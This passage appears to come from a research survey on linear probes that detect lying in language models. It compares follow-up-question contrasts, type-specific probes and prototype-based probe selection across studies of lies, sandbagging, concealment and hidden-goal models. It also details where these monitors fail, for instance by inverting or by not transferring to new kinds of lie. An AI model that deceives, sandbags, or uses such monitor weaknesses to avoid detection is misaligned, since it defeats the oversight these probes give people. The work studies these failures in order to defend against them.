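When the model is asked "Did you respond truthfully?", "Yes" is a lie if it has lied, and "No" is a lie if it hasn't. Anything in the conversation that adds the same amount to both answers' scores cancels out.

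The earlier example of guarded wording shows why this could help. There, the probe's score was $2x_1 + 6x_2 - 10$, where $x_1$ tracked deception and $x_2$ tracked guardedness, and it ranked guarded honest answers (+8) above relaxed lies (−8). Suppose the prefilled replies change only $x_1$:

| Conversation | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and guarded ($x_2 = 3$) | 8 | 10 | −2 |
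| Lying and relaxed ($x_2 = 0$) | −8 | −10 | +2 |

The contrast ranks the lie above the honest answer even though the probe still gives guardedness three times as much weight as deception. In practice, the FIBS linear probe converts each layer's score to a probability before subtracting, so the effect of the context doesn't cancel completely. The method also depends on the model representing its own earlier answer as true or false, because otherwise neither reply will look more like a lie than the other.

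A nearest-prototype detector with two prototypes could use the same subtraction, because its score is also linear. The subtraction cancels less for a novelty detector, because how much a reply adds to a squared distance depends on where the conversation's activation already is.

However, a shared question isn't enough. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors also answered one but still failed on new types. Moustafa and colleagues' probes inverted on denied knowledge despite a follow-up question. The FIBS probes also had training examples in which either "yes" or "no" could be a lie, and they usually compared both replies. These differences could explain why the question helped the FIBS probes more, but the published comparisons don't isolate their effects.

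### Stronger models may have more to report

A model can't give a useful answer about its own honesty if it doesn't represent whether its statement was true. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.80 without fine-tuning, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99, which left so little room for improvement that attempts to fine-tune larger models were inconclusive. Some of this success came from easier evidence, because the larger model's input included prompts that pressured or instructed it to lie.

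Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On prompted lies, every detector's accuracy rose with the models' scores on a general capability index, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Parameter count can be a misleading measure of capability. On the same index, Llama-3.3-70B, which many deception studies use, scores below a recent Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters.

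Capability could therefore explain some of the difference between the fine-tuned Gemma detectors and the FIBS probes, which did best on newer and usually larger models. It can't explain the different results on the hidden-goal models from Cooney and colleagues that the FIBS study used. The FIBS results also make it unlikely that on-policy training data is essential, because FIBS contains almost no text from the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed. Hopkins and colleagues trained on the models' own lies and still got poor transfer.

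### More examples or more kinds of example

The main scaling experiment on FIBS varied only the number of transcripts. Every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps. Performance at monitoring agents kept improving up to the full dataset, but AUROC usually rose by less than 0.01 between 39,000 and about 153,000 transcripts.

In a separate experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families. They trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B and repeated each comparison with ten random orderings of the families. With 6,000 transcripts, using more than one family improved the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 in the comparisons where the gain was statistically clear. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. With 3,000, the results varied too much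 to tell whether using more families helped.

This is weak support for the idea that training on many types of lie produces a general detector. But the families aren't types of lie in the usual sense. Nineteen of them share the same construction with a follow-up question, so even a probe trained on one family might learn from true and false replies to both kinds of first answer. The test also used only agent monitoring, and variety could matter more for hidden goals or political falsehoods.

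Other results on mixed training are consistent with this. When Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was never the best training set. Ying and colleagues got high scores on all their datasets with a single probe, but they had trained it on examples from every dataset.

Varying the style of the training examples has a clearer benefit. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but their scores fell sharply when the writing style changed. After training on examples in several styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. Evidently the activations still contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original training data was too narrow for the probes to learn to use it.

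New styles are a much smaller change than new kinds of deception. In the same study, probes still transferred badly between different sources of deception, and choosing a different layer didn't fix this. A single component of the activations gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered most of the signal. Training on varied styles can teach a probe to ignore style, but it can't provide examples of a deceptive feature that appears only in another kind of lie.

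### One probe for each type

A researcher could train a separate probe for each kind of deception and choose among the probes, instead of training one general probe. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction for each of their sixteen kinds of deception, trained a probe on each pair, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
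|---|---|
| Standard instruction-pair probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The improvement was uneven. On lies about known facts from MASK, the standard probe did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On sandbagging, the standard probe scored 0.518 and a probe for concealment scored 0.657. On the convincing game, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and the best alternative scored 0.985.

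The figure of 0.797 overestimates the performance a user would get. Natarajan and colleagues ran every probe on each dataset and reported the best result, so they chose the probe using the test labels. Taking the best of many scores also favours lucky results. To check for this, they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between the probes were therefore at least partly real, but choosing among them still required labelled examples of the target type of deception.

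They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception, so that they could pick the matching probe by name. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with about three expected from random rankings. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but probes named for other types often work better. On the ten original datasets, even the average of 0.797 was well below the scores of probes trained on those datasets, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

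### Using prototypes to choose a probe

A monitor usually won't know which kind of lie to look for. Prototypes might help it choose. Suppose $c_k$ is the average activation for conversations where lies of type $k$ are likely, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ belong to that type's probe. The detector could find the nearest prototype and use its probe:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \|x-c_k\|^2, \qquad s(x) = w_{k^*}^\top x + b_{k^*}$$

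Natarajan and colleagues didn't test such a system, but their averages give a rough idea of how accurate it would have to be. Assume that it assigns each dataset to one probe, and that a wrong choice does no worse than the standard probe. To match the best single probe, it would need to choose the best type-specific probe for a share $q$ of the datasets, where

$$0.797q + 0.689(1-q) = 0.721$$

This gives $q \approx 0.30$. The real requirement could be much higher, because a badly chosen probe might invert.

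The prototypes would need to come from realistic conversations. The type-specific probes were all trained on the same factual statements, so the averages of their training activations would differ mainly because of the instructions. A long report from an agent might not resemble any of these averages. But realistic conversations of each type could be easier to collect than labelled lies, since a prototype only has to represent the situation. For example, a set of conversations in which a company spokesperson faces awkward questions could provide a prototype without anyone deciding which replies are honest.

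The system might also send lies and honest answers from the same situation to different probes. Their scores could then differ because the probes have different scales, even if neither probe detects the lie. Choosing the probe using only the conversation before the answer would prevent this, because the choice would be the same whether or not the model lied.

The transfer results from Hopkins and colleagues give some reason to think that similarity could guide the choice of probe. If training on lies about ASCII tasks helps a probe detect lies about chess because the situations are similar, a conversation's distance to each prototype might predict which probe to trust. If a conversation is far from every prototype, the probes may all fail, so the system could send it to a human reviewer instead of relying on a score.
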